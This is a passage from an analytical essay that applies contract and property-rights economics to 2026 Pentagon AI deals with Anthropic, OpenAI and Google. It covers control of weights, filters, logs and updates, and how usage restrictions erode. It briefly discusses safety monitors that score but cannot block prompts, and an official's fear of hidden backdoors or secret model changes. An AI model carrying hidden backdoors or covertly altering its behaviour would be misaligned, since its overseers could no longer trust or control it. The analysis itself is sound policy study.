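In the hold-up calculations, the two sides split the gains according to their outside options, which depend largely on what each side controls. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can stop serving the state when talks fail, but a state with its own copy can keep using it without the lab. Economists who study ownership use this difference in control to explain who decides cases the contract does not cover, and who is willing to invest before those cases arise.

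### Ownership as the right to fill gaps

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, separated the specific rights that a contract spells out from the residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. For example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book under a contract that doesn't mention a second print run. If the publisher then wants more copies, the owner of the press decides whether to print them. The two sides will probably agree on a price, but a printer who owns the press, and so can refuse, gets more of the gain than one who works on the publisher's press.

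According to *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, an owner may use an asset in any way "not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom, or any law". The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term is close to this definition without the limits of contract and custom. In his memo, Hegseth therefore asked for something like an owner's freedom over how the military uses a model, though not ownership itself, since the Department could not resell Claude or shut out Anthropic's other customers. Under a usage policy, the lab holds back a few uses and the customer gets the rest. Where the policy is vague about which uses are held back, the party that can act on its own reading decides.

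*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats the owner's power as a single right, the right to keep others from using the asset. In its example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that makes a cruise worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the training costs, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the tycoon can replace the skipper, so the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, receives 120, and learns the cuisine.

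Claude's use in Palantir's Maven system resembles the example of the skipper's yacht, with the lab as the chef, the Department as the tycoon, and Palantir as the owner of the boat. A lab that spends 60 on a version worth 100 to the Department would expect to receive 33 if it had to bargain with both Palantir and the Department, compared with 50 if it dealt with the Department directly. The comparison is rough, because Palantir contributes much more than the equivalent of a boat.

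### The hold-up sums with control added

In the original hold-up example, only the state wanted the classified version, so the lab expected to get 50 from bargaining and did not spend the 60 needed to build it. Now suppose that the lab hosts the model and could sell the version to an allied government for 40 if the talks fail. A deal with the state is worth 60 more than that sale, and the lab gets half of this gain on top of its 40. The total of 70 exceeds the building cost of 60, so the lab builds the version.

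The state could also invest 30 to connect the model to state databases and train staff to use it, which would add 50 to the model's value. If the lab can switch the model off, those connections are worthless without the lab's agreement, and the state must share the extra 50 equally with the lab. The state does not invest because it expects to receive only 25 after spending 30.

Suppose instead that the state holds the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Without the lab's updates and support, the state could still keep four-fifths of the value, or 80 of the original 100 and 40 of the 50 from integration. It has to bargain over only the last 10 of the integration gain, so it expects 45 of the 50 and integrates. But if the state also insists on being the only user, the lab can bargain only over the 20 that its support adds to the basic model. The lab then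 receives 10, or 15 once the state has integrated, and will not spend 60 for that.

| Who controls the model | Lab expects from building (cost 60) | State expects from integrating (cost 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab hosts it and can resell the version | 70, so it builds | 25, so it does not integrate |
| State holds the weights and is the only user | 10 to 15, so it does not build | 45, so it would integrate |

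Neither arrangement leads both parties to invest, which is Grossman and Hart's main point. Giving one party control strengthens its reason to invest and weakens the other's, so control should go to the party whose investment matters more. Here that is the lab, because without the model there is nothing to integrate. State control is better if the lab would have trained the model for its commercial customers anyway, because the model is then worth 120 under state control (150 less the 30 for integration) and 100 under lab control. Since most of a lab's spending serves all its customers, the theory gives some support to the Department's wish for control over general models such as Claude, and less for versions that only a government would want.

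Software also differs from a yacht in that both sides can have a copy. A lab can give the Department the weights and still sell the model to everyone else, as long as the Department does not demand sole use. This eases the conflict over the existing model, but not over the next one.

*The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The calculations above also simplify by treating a lab as one person with one set of interests. More than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, and a lab that loses the people who train its models loses some of its bargaining power.

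### What there is to control in an AI model

A printing press is a single object, but what the military can do with a deployed model depends on several things, which different parties may control.

Whoever controls the model's weights and the servers that host them can shut the other party out. Filters are programs that check requests and answers and may block them. A filter that blocks requests to assemble an American's location history is in effect an interpretation of the word "surveillance", and it applies immediately, with no need for either side's lawyers to settle the meaning first.

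Grossman and Hart mention in a footnote that the right to audit may itself be a residual right, in which case what a party knows depends on what it owns. Logs record what users asked, so a lab without them cannot tell whether its customer is keeping a promise, even when a breach would count as observable in the theory.

Updates matter because a delivered model does not improve by itself. Suppose a frozen copy becomes 10% less valuable to the Department each month as rival models overtake it. After six months, it would have about 53% of its original value. The Department could keep running it indefinitely, but would have more and more reason to return to a lab for a replacement.

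Finally, the lab and the government share control over the staff with security clearance, who connect the lab to classified work. The lab employs them, but the government decides whether they may enter the building.

| | Anthropic, before the 2026 break | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and hosting | Delivered to the Department or a prime contractor; Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model | Cloud only, with no copies on devices such as drones | Access through an interface, including on Google's infrastructure; classified arrangement unpublished |
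| Filters | A monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them | "Full discretion" over a safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates | Google must help adjust settings and filters on request |
| Logs | Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores | OpenAI says it can verify compliance; its access to logs is unpublished | Unpublished |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a replacement; the Department and cloud providers test it | OpenAI updates its classifiers; terms for new models unpublished | Unpublished |
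| Cleared staff | Answer the Department's feedback and requests on testing | Engineers work alongside military users; safety researchers "in the loop" | Unpublished for classified work |
| Say over lawful uses | Two contractual bans | The limited bans in the published extract | No right to "control or veto" |

The evidence about Anthropic is the best of the three because it comes from undisputed findings in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Nobody can patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one to replace it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests that the new model must pass before the Department uses it.

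Under Hart and Moore's definition, the Department had an owner's power over each copy of Claude it had already received, and Anthropic had that power over the next model. The D.C. Circuit judges seem to have recognized the importance of this division before they ruled. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they pointed to the Department's reliance on regular updates with built-in safeguards. They then asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery.

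OpenAI's arrangement gives the company much more power, if its description is accurate. OpenAI argues that keeping the model in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a copy on the weapon itself. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but keeping the model in the cloud protects less against uses before launch. A model in a data centre can rank 200 targets and pass the list to a weapon that needs no language model.

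It is also unclear whether OpenAI is allowed to use the power it describes. The published extract lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", so if an OpenAI filter blocked a lawful use that no restriction covered, the Department could claim a breach. OpenAI might rely on the phrase "well-established safety and oversight protocols", or on the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, which might contain one.

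### "Control or veto" and the offer of exceptions

Google's agreement allocates residual rights more explicitly than the others. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The government therefore decides on any lawful use that the agreement doesn't otherwise forbid. Google could still object that a use was illegal, but government lawyers would normally answer that question too.

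It is unclear whether a safety filter counts as a "veto". If a filter on Gemini blocked a request to rank targets, Google would not be forbidding an attack, but it would be stopping officers from using Gemini to choose targets, and the Department could call that a veto. Google's duty to help adjust filters mostly resolves the doubt in the Department's favour, since the Department can ask Google to let such requests through. As Axios observed, this duty is the sharpest difference from OpenAI's "full discretion". The disputed "minimal refusal rates" text suggests that the Department wanted something similar from OpenAI.

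Google defends the deal as ordinary commercial practice, and in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), a spokesperson called access to its commercial models, including on Google's own infrastructure, a responsible approach. If Google's servers also host the classified service, the company could physically switch Gemini off, but it has signed away the right to do so because it objects to a lawful government decision. The employees who protested expected Google to have even less control, warning that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

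If Under Secretary Michael's account of the December 4, 2025 meeting is right, Anthropic offered something closer to shared control, in which the Department could phone to request exceptions. These calls could only have widened the Department's freedom, but property-rights theory suggests why it might still have disliked them. Each call would start a new negotiation over a use that only Anthropic could approve. If that use were worth 50 to the Department in an emergency and nothing a day later, Anthropic could in principle demand 25 for its consent.

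There is no sign in the record that Anthropic meant to demand money or policy concessions in return for exceptions. But a commander who expects to get an exception by phone may not prepare a substitute for Claude, and then depends on Anthropic's answer. With an absolute ban, the Department at least knows which work to give to another supplier.

### Formal and real authority

A party can have the right to decide without being able to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager may have the right to choose between projects without knowing which are any good. A subordinate who has studied them recommends one, and the manager accepts if their interests are close enough.

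If the manager learns enough to choose independently in 20% of cases, and the subordinate is well informed in 90% of the rest, the subordinate's recommendation settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all cases, even though the manager has the right to decide them all. When the manager investigates more, the subordinate's advice counts less often, so the subordinate has less reason to become informed. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a manager may do better by being too busy to interfere, or by handing over the right to decide.

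Anthropic's contracts prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, which gave it formal authority over these uses but almost no real authority, because it could not see how the Department used Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

OpenAI's engineers should know more. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained allow the company's staff to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, to help government employees set up and use the system. OpenAI would then get its information from people whose job is to make the product work for the customer. The safety researchers might use that information differently, but OpenAI has not explained what being "in the loop" entitles them to see or stop.

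The same theory also applies to the Department. An officer who takes the top five names from a model's ranking of 200 has formal authority over the strike, but much of the real authority lies with the model, and so indirectly with the people who trained it and set its filters. Hegseth overlooks this influence when he complains about a company's "veto power". A lab with no right to refuse anything could still shape thousands of decisions through its choice of training data. This supports the Department's demand to test and understand a model more than its demand for "any lawful use".

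### Quality that no contract can specify

Control also affects the parts of performance that nobody can write into a contract. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied this in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), mainly using the example of prisons. Suppose a company that owns a prison can save 10 by hiring less experienced guards, but the resulting increase in violence does 15 of harm that no contract measures. The company can do this without permission and keep the 10, leaving society 5 worse off. A public employee running the prison would need the government's approval and would gain little from the saving.

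Private control has an advantage when quality depends on new ideas. Suppose a better training scheme is worth 20, and the manager must receive at least 8 for the effort to be worthwhile. An owner who can bargain for half the benefit receives 10 and goes ahead. A public employee whom the government could partly replace might receive only 5 and would not go ahead. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore found a strong case for private production of weapons, but a strong case for public provision of foreign policy, police and armed forces.

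A language model in military use belongs partly in each category. A company makes it, as companies make missiles, but it does some of the armed forces' work when it ranks targets. Much of its quality is hard to specify, including how it treats doubtful evidence that a building is military.

If the Department controls the filters, it can remove a check that prevents 15 in harm to strangers because the check causes its own analysts 10 in delays. Its incentive is the same as that of the prison contractor who hires cheaper guards, since it gains from the change and others bear the harm. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assume that the government cares about the quality its citizens receive, but that assumption is less safe for foreign civilians or for people whom an agency has secretly flagged. A lab that controls the filters has a similar incentive to cut corners, because good monitoring takes computing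 power and staff time, and on a classified network no outsider can tell whether the lab is doing it well.

### What a state keeps by being a state

Grossman and Hart say that the owner of a machine has every right over it that the owner has not given away and that the government "has not taken by force". The government is an outsider in their model, but in a Pentagon contract it is also the customer. Even if a lab keeps its weights, servers and filters, its customer has government powers over them.

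Some of these powers come with being a federal buyer. Ordinary procurement rules require contractors to keep working during a dispute, a duty that commercial contracts seldom contain, as Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Officials also write reports on each contractor's performance, which later buyers consult and which cannot be obtained through freedom-of-information requests. A lab that hosts its own model could switch it off during a dispute, but doing so might break its contract and hurt its chances of winning others.

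The government also has powers as lawmaker and regulator. It can widen "any lawful use" without renegotiating the contract by changing what is lawful. It can also use a patented invention without the owner's permission and owe only compensation. That power would be of limited use with a language model, because a patent licence does not include the secret weights. Physical possession of the weights therefore protects a lab better than intellectual property law does.

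The government also controls clearances, and refusals have been very hard to challenge since the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan*. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but the Department could weaken that safeguard by declining to clear replacements for people who leave.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's rules for compulsory orders under the Act generally allow a supplier to refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or who orders something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it does not supply Claude without its two restrictions. The government could have made a good reply: the restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, so removing them would not create a different product. A lab that had trained the restrictions into its model would have a better argument, since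 the order would require it to make something new. Nobody has tested either argument in this dispute, because Hegseth used the supply-chain label instead.

### The sovereign acts doctrine and *Winstar*

The sovereign acts doctrine often protects the government from paying damages when its use of public powers disrupts one of its own contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it promptly. The government agency running the railways then stopped carrying silk by freight, and the price fell before the silk arrived. The Supreme Court denied compensation because the government as a contracting party is not liable for its "public and general" acts as a sovereign. A private seller would not have been liable for a delay caused by a government embargo either, so the doctrine gives the government the same protection.

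*United States v. Winstar* shows the limits of the protection. Congress had abolished an accounting treatment that the government had promised to savings banks. Justice David Souter's lead opinion refused to treat the new law as public and general, because much of its effect was to release the government from its own promises. The more the government benefits as a contracting party, the weaker its claim to be acting merely as a sovereign. Seven justices agreed that the government was liable, but fewer than five joined Souter's reasoning on this point.

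The doctrine would probably give the Department a strong defence against OpenAI if Congress passed a general law that let every agency use purchased location data with AI and overrode private restrictions of all kinds. But if the Department itself issued a rule cancelling the restrictions in its AI contracts, it would look like a party escaping its own bargain, and OpenAI would probably have the stronger case under *Winstar*.

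OpenAI might still gain little from winning. The banks in *Winstar* had lost measurable sums, whereas a lab may lose no money when the Department uses its model for forbidden surveillance. *Winstar* therefore makes it expensive for the government to break financial promises but does little to protect a usage restriction.

### The arguments for control by each side

The government's simplest argument is about accountability, since voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the heads of AI companies. Amodei accepted much of this when he wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic maintained that it was limiting what it sold and had never objected to a particular operation.

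Reliability is the more practical argument. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In the September ruling, Judge Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under that wording, the Department's own reading of the contract defines what counts as interference. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a black box than other companies' models.

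The Department's experience with older equipment also gives it a legitimate reason to want a model's weights and the ability to adjust them, one unrelated to surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, on aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. The services lacked rights to technical data they needed, which limited how they could maintain the aircraft. In August 2025 the Department published a guide to securing such rights over AI systems, so that it can modify and upgrade them, without the original developer if necessary.

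The labs can argue that they know where their models fail. In January, Amodei described Anthropic's proposed limits as coming from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", and denied that he was second-guessing military expertise. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, authority should go to the better-informed party if its interests are close enough to those of the party it serves. Anthropic is probably better informed about whether Claude can reliably choose targets, but the Department is better informed about whether a particular strike is necessary.

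The dispute over surveillance is different because Anthropic objected partly because existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible. That is a judgment about what the law should be, and a company has a weaker claim to make it for everyone, though it still has a strong claim to decide what it will sell. Even the America First Policy Institute agrees that a company may decline the government's business. That right protects a company less if declining can lead to a sanction.

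The court cases suggest that the control a lab needs to enforce its restrictions can also make it look like a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's best defence against the supply-chain label was that it had no control over delivered models, which is also why it could not enforce its restrictions. OpenAI, by contrast, advertises that it runs its own filters and can change them at any time. By Katsas's reasoning, a supplier in OpenAI's position would pose more of a risk than Anthropic did if it disagreed with the Department, because it could block a function immediately, without delivering a new model. For now, OpenAI's good relations with the Department protect it.

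### What control predicts

If property-rights theory is right, the outcome of unclear cases will depend more on who has technical control than on the contract's wording. Google's and OpenAI's restrictions are both vague, but the theory predicts that disputes with OpenAI will appear as complaints about blocked requests, while Google's filters will gradually come to match the Department's interpretation. It also predicts that the Department will press to hold model weights and adjust filters, and that labs that keep hosting their models will be more willing to pay for government-only versions than labs that hand over the weights.

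Incomplete contract theory predicts that a customer who fears a switch-off will hesitate to build on a model the supplier hosts, yet the Department accepted a cloud-only deployment from OpenAI. The Department may feel safe because it can turn to other suppliers, or because OpenAI has less control than it claims. The "System Oversight" section could show which explanation is right, if the government ever released it.

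It would be stronger evidence against the theory if Google refused to loosen a filter, citing the words "should not be used for", and the Department accepted the refusal. It would also count against it if the Department held a lab's weights and still gave up a lawful and useful operation because of a vague restriction the lab could not enforce.

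## Renegotiation and erosion

A usage restriction can weaken after both sides sign the contract, even if the restriction's wording stays the same. OpenAI's and Google's 2026 deals revised contracts that were less than a year old, and OpenAI revised its terms again three days after signing. How much a revision matters depends partly on how it comes about.

### Four ways a restriction weakens

The most visible way to erode a safety clause is amendment, in which the parties agree to change the words. Google reportedly did this in April 2026, when it accepted the wording "any lawful government purpose". Both parties must sign an amendment, so the state has to offer or threaten something, and renewal dates are a convenient time to do so. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* (2026), a law firm's guide to selling AI to the government, describes a White House budget office instruction to modify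 existing contracts for language models before extending them. The instruction concerns political bias in models, but a supplier that refuses any change at that point risks losing the extension.

A restriction can also weaken when its words stay the same but their accepted meaning changes. The Department has changed the meaning of its own term "responsible AI". Its 2021 principles required personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and to remain responsible for how they used AI. As McCarter & English explain, the January 2026 strategy defines "Responsible AI" as models without ideological tuning and without usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. If a supplier promised "responsible AI" under the old definition, its own usage restrictions might now violate that promise.

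Under non-enforcement, nobody acts on a breach, though the clause's words and meaning stay the same. This requires no signature and leaves almost no trace. Suppose that a lab loses 3 units of goodwill each time it objects and the equivalent of 1 unit from each doubtful use. Objecting to any single use would lose the lab more than the use itself, so it lets the use pass. After 30 such uses the lab has lost 30 units, although a single objection at the start, with a loss of 3, might have prevented most of them.

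Finally, the state can replace the supplier. When Hegseth cut off Anthropic, the company's two restrictions stayed in its contract unchanged, but the Department began moving its work to models sold on weaker terms. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that relies partly on private sources, reports that Claude was then the only language model running on the Department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms had therefore covered all language model use on those networks, and would soon cover none of it.

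### Contracts as reference points

In the hold-up calculations, renegotiation caused no further harm once the two sides had agreed on a split. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) dropped that assumption. They argued that a contract also shapes what each party feels entitled to, and that a party who gets less will retaliate against the other.

Their example is a caterer hired six months before a wedding, when the family has many to choose from. A week before the wedding, neither side can easily find anyone else. A judge could establish whether the caterer served food, but not whether the cake was any good. A caterer who feels cheated can skimp on the ingredients or refuse to discuss last-minute worries. This is called shading, which means that a party meets the letter of the contract but performs grudgingly because it feels unfairly treated.

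In the model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. Its grievance is the gap between that outcome and the actual one, and the party shades until the other side has lost an amount equal to a fixed fraction of that grievance. Suppose a product costs the seller 10 and is worth 20 to the buyer, the contract allows any price from 10 to 20, and they settle on 14. The buyer felt entitled to a price of 10 and has a grievance of 4, while the seller felt entitled to 20 and has a grievance of 6. If the fraction is one half, the buyer's shading costs the seller 2 and the seller's shading costs the buyer 3, so they lose 5 of the 10 they gained by trading. The loss would be the same at any price in the range because the two grievances always add up to 10.

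A fixed price of 15 avoids the quarrel and preserves the full gain of 10. But if the seller's cost is 16, the seller will not deliver at 15. The flexible contract would allow that trade, which is worth 4, with only 2 lost to shading. With these numbers, the flexible contract is better only if the high cost is more than about 71% likely.

A vague restriction resembles the price range. OpenAI can feel entitled to a broad reading of "high-stakes decisions" and the Department to the narrowest one, so any practice in between disappoints both. The lab might respond by fixing faults slowly or sending less experienced engineers, and the Department might delay clearances.

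Hart and Moore also consider parties who judge their treatment by other people's deals. Hegseth did this when he pointed to vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, whereas Anthropic judged by its own contract. The Department had accepted both restrictions in July 2025, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Each side could therefore believe that the other was asking for a concession.

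How much a party resents a change may also depend on who makes it. Hart and Moore suggest that workers can blame the government when inflation erodes their pay, but get angry with their employer when it cuts their nominal pay. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should resent it less if Congress loosens surveillance law than if the Department loosens its own directive on autonomous weapons, even if both changes weaken the contract equally.

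### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible contract with a range of prices up to 140. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The seller's cost was 20 with 80% probability and 80 otherwise. Only the flexible contract allowed trade at the high cost.

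After learning the price, the seller chose the quality. Normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. A buyer who expected sellers to care only about money would always choose the flexible contract, because it allowed more trades.

Buyers chose the flexible contract only half the time. When costs were low, sellers with rigid contracts provided normal quality in 94% of trades, at an average price of 40.7. Under flexible contracts, buyers paid an average of 51.1 and received normal quality only 75% of the time. Buyers earned more on average from rigid contracts (77.9) than from flexible ones (68.9), even though rigid contracts prevented trade about one time in five.

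When Fehr and colleagues capped the price range at 95, just enough to allow trade at the high cost, normal quality in high-cost trades rose from 70% to 95%, although sellers received slightly less. When they replaced the auction with terms drawn at random from earlier auction results, normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, which suggests that sellers accept a low price more readily when they have competed for it.

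The Pentagon deals fit that condition poorly. OpenAI negotiated its February agreement between a Wednesday and a Friday, according to thezvi, while the Department was threatening a rival. Several companies wanted the business, but terms reached this way are less likely to seem fair than terms set by an open auction.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder published a follow-up four years later, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, which added these two features of real contracts. It analysed data from 692 subjects, including the earlier baseline sessions. In one condition, buyers with flexible contracts could announce the prices they planned to pay, without being bound by them. When costs were low, the shading rate under flexible contracts fell from 23% to 12%, compared with 4% under rigid contracts. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one provoked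 much more shading. The assurance about the NSA that OpenAI reported is a similar promise. This evidence suggests that such assurances reduce shading but provoke more of it if broken.

In the other condition, the buyer could discard the contract and set a new price, and the seller had no veto. The results depended on how the buyer used this power.

| Buyer's choice under a rigid contract | How often sellers shaded |
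|---|---|
| Keeps the agreed price when costs are low | About 6%, the same as when revision is impossible |
| Raises the price when costs are high, so that trade can go ahead | 15% |
| Lowers the agreed price when costs are low | 52% |

Sellers did not expect more than the agreed price just because the buyer could raise it. They reacted strongly only when the buyer took back something they had won. Such cuts occurred in only 4% of low-cost cases under rigid contracts, partly because the auctions had already pushed prices close to the minimum.

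When contracts could be revised, buyers also earned more from rigid ones that fixed a price than from flexible ones (85.4 compared with 80.8). For a usage restriction, this favours an exact ban, with exceptions agreed as needed, over a ban softened in advance by words like "appropriate". Anthropic's reported offer of exceptions by phone would have worked roughly this way.

The experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers, and the buyers, unlike the Department, could not punish a seller who shaded. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with anything, but the secret changes to Claude that Michael feared would be an extreme form of shading. By that logic, a customer who forces new terms on a supplier has more reason to fear shading afterwards.

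Milder shading would be hard to detect. If the Department asked Google to loosen a filter, Google could loosen only the filter named in the request and leave a similar one in place until somebody complained.

### The people outside the bargain

In the laboratory experiments, the person who lost from a contract revision could retaliate. Safety clauses often protect people who cannot retaliate, which makes the clauses easier to bargain away.

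Suppose a restriction costs the state 20 and is worth 15 to the lab. The state can pay the lab 17.5 to drop it, which leaves each of them 2.5 better off. But the restriction also protected outsiders, perhaps Americans whose location records the state can buy, and they lose 30 when it goes. Subtracting the parties' joint gain of 5 leaves a net loss of 25.

If the outsiders could bargain, they could save the restriction by paying the lab 6, because keeping it would then be worth 21 to the lab and dropping it would be worth only 20 to the state. But they have no part in the negotiation. If the 30 stands for $30 million spread over three million people, each loses $10, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. On a classified network, they would probably never hear of the change.

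One objection is that the state already represents these people. If the Department counted the harm to Americans in full, dropping the restriction would leave it 10 worse off, so it would not ask to drop it. The example assumes that the Department ignores the harm. That assumption is too pessimistic for a department that answers to Congress and the courts, but more realistic for secret programmes and for foreign civilians, who have no vote. Warren also complained that Hegseth had gutted the offices Congress set up to prevent civilian harm, which were the closest that outsiders had to representatives inside the Department.

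The lab may also take some of the harm into account, because its staff or customers care about it. In the example, the lab would keep the restriction if it counted more than a sixth of the outsiders' loss as its own, since 15 plus a sixth of 30 is 20. If dropping the restriction were worth 40 to the state, the lab would have to count more than five-sixths. A sanction makes the restriction harder to keep, because even a lab that valued it at 35 would give it up to avoid losing 50.

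Price terms are less likely to erode than safety clauses because a price change moves money from one party to the other, and the party that loses money objects. When the parties drop a safety clause, the people who lose most may not know it existed.

### Changes in terms, 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main known changes in what AI companies allow governments to do. Each change is relative to the company's earlier position or, where the Department replaced one company with another, to the terms of the company it dropped.

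| Date | Change | Direction | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google decides not to renew Project Maven and publishes AI principles against weapons and some surveillance | Tighter | Employee revolt |
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still forbids developing weapons | Looser | The company's interest in national security work |
| June 2024 | Anthropic lets selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | Looser | The company's interest in government customers |
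| February 2025 | Google removes its pledges on weapons and surveillance | Looser | The company's own choice, amid competition over AI |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic offers to drop all but two of its restrictions | Looser, but never signed | The Department's demands |
| February 6, 2026 | A contract version provides for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" | Looser, if signed | The Department's request |
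| February 27, 2026 | The Department starts to replace Claude and signs OpenAI's classified deal | Looser | The "any lawful use" policy and a willing rival |
| March 2, 2026 | OpenAI's contract gains two sentences on surveillance | Tighter | Public criticism |
| April 2026 | Google accepts "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks | Looser | The same policy, after rivals had signed |
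| 2026 | The GSA drafts a clause against refusals for civilian agencies | Looser, as drafted | Administration policy |

Google has moved furthest from its earlier limits. Thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Google then adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that pledge in 2025 and then signed the classified deal, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Lawyers she interviewed considered the deal's terms weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, although he cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

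In 2024, OpenAI replaced a clear category in its usage policy with a less clear one. The policy had forbidden "military and warfare" uses. The new version prohibited harming people or developing weapons, and a spokesperson mentioned cybersecurity tools that the company was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Military work that harmed nobody directly, such as logistics, became acceptable, and what counted as "harm" was open to argument.

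Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations when it made its 2024 exception for intelligence analysis. No government ultimatum is known to have preceded that change, OpenAI's change or Google's 2025 revision. Each company rewrote a document that it alone controlled. A company can weaken a usage policy or a set of principles more easily than a contract term, because it doesn't need another party's consent.

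thezvi reports that both sides made concessions in Anthropic's final talks with the Department. Late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow use under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as long as Claude did not have to analyse bulk data on Americans from public sources and third parties. The Department was willing to remove most uses of the phrase "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers considered an escape hatch, but insisted on the bulk data analysis. This account needs some caution because it also describes Anthropic's engineers as able to monitor queries, whereas Judge Lin later found that the company could not see the Department's prompts.

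If the account of the talks is right, OpenAI's March amendment is puzzling, because the Department agreed to a sentence covering the use of commercially acquired personal information within days of refusing to give Anthropic a limit on bulk data. The Department may have needed OpenAI's cooperation more after expelling Anthropic, or been unwilling to make the same concession to a company it was punishing. It may also read OpenAI's sentence so narrowly that it gave up little, in which case the only tightening of 2026 restricts the Department less than it appears to.

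The table lists the "minimal refusal rates" text only as a request because OpenAI says the document was a draft it rejected. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released papers were marked as drafts. Days after withdrawing the government's confirmation, its lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Department spokesman added that no "active" contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, which would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained it. OpenAI says it never agreed to such language, a denial that covers earlier contracts too. The Intercept had not received the correct document when it published its account in September 2026.

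The GSA has gone from a draft clause to an October policy that buyers can already use, but it has not yet issued a regulation. If the final regulation keeps the rule against "discretionary policies," civilian agencies could use a standard form to loosen suppliers' terms without negotiating with each company.

### Standard wording and the loss of meaning

Standard forms can also weaken a clause. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) argues that a clause can lose its meaning when lawyers copy it by rote and add small variations that nobody thinks through, and calls the result a contractual black hole. In Bernstein's summary of the idea (*Black Hole Apparitions*, 2017), courts and industry bodies have also not confirmed what such clauses mean.

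Almost nobody in the market seemed to understand the *pari passu* ("on equal footing") clause in government bonds. From 2011, New York courts interpreted one version of it in a way that the market rejected. Investors who had refused Argentina's debt restructuring used that interpretation to stop the country paying the creditors who had accepted. Contract theory would predict a quick change in the wording, since the ruling put a multitrillion-dollar market at risk. But Choi and colleagues found that meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014, after governments had issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the old wording.

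In AI contracts, "appropriate" is the word most likely to lose its meaning in the same way. It comes from the Department's weapons directive, it qualifies the human oversight in Google's clause, and the Department proposed it to Anthropic. Because the deals are classified, no court is likely to settle what it requires, so each copy may persuade the next lawyer that the word has an established meaning. The comparison is also weaker because only a handful of companies have signed such contracts, and Anthropic's lawyers fought over this word rather than copying it by rote. The risk will grow as the Department puts standard language into every AI contract.

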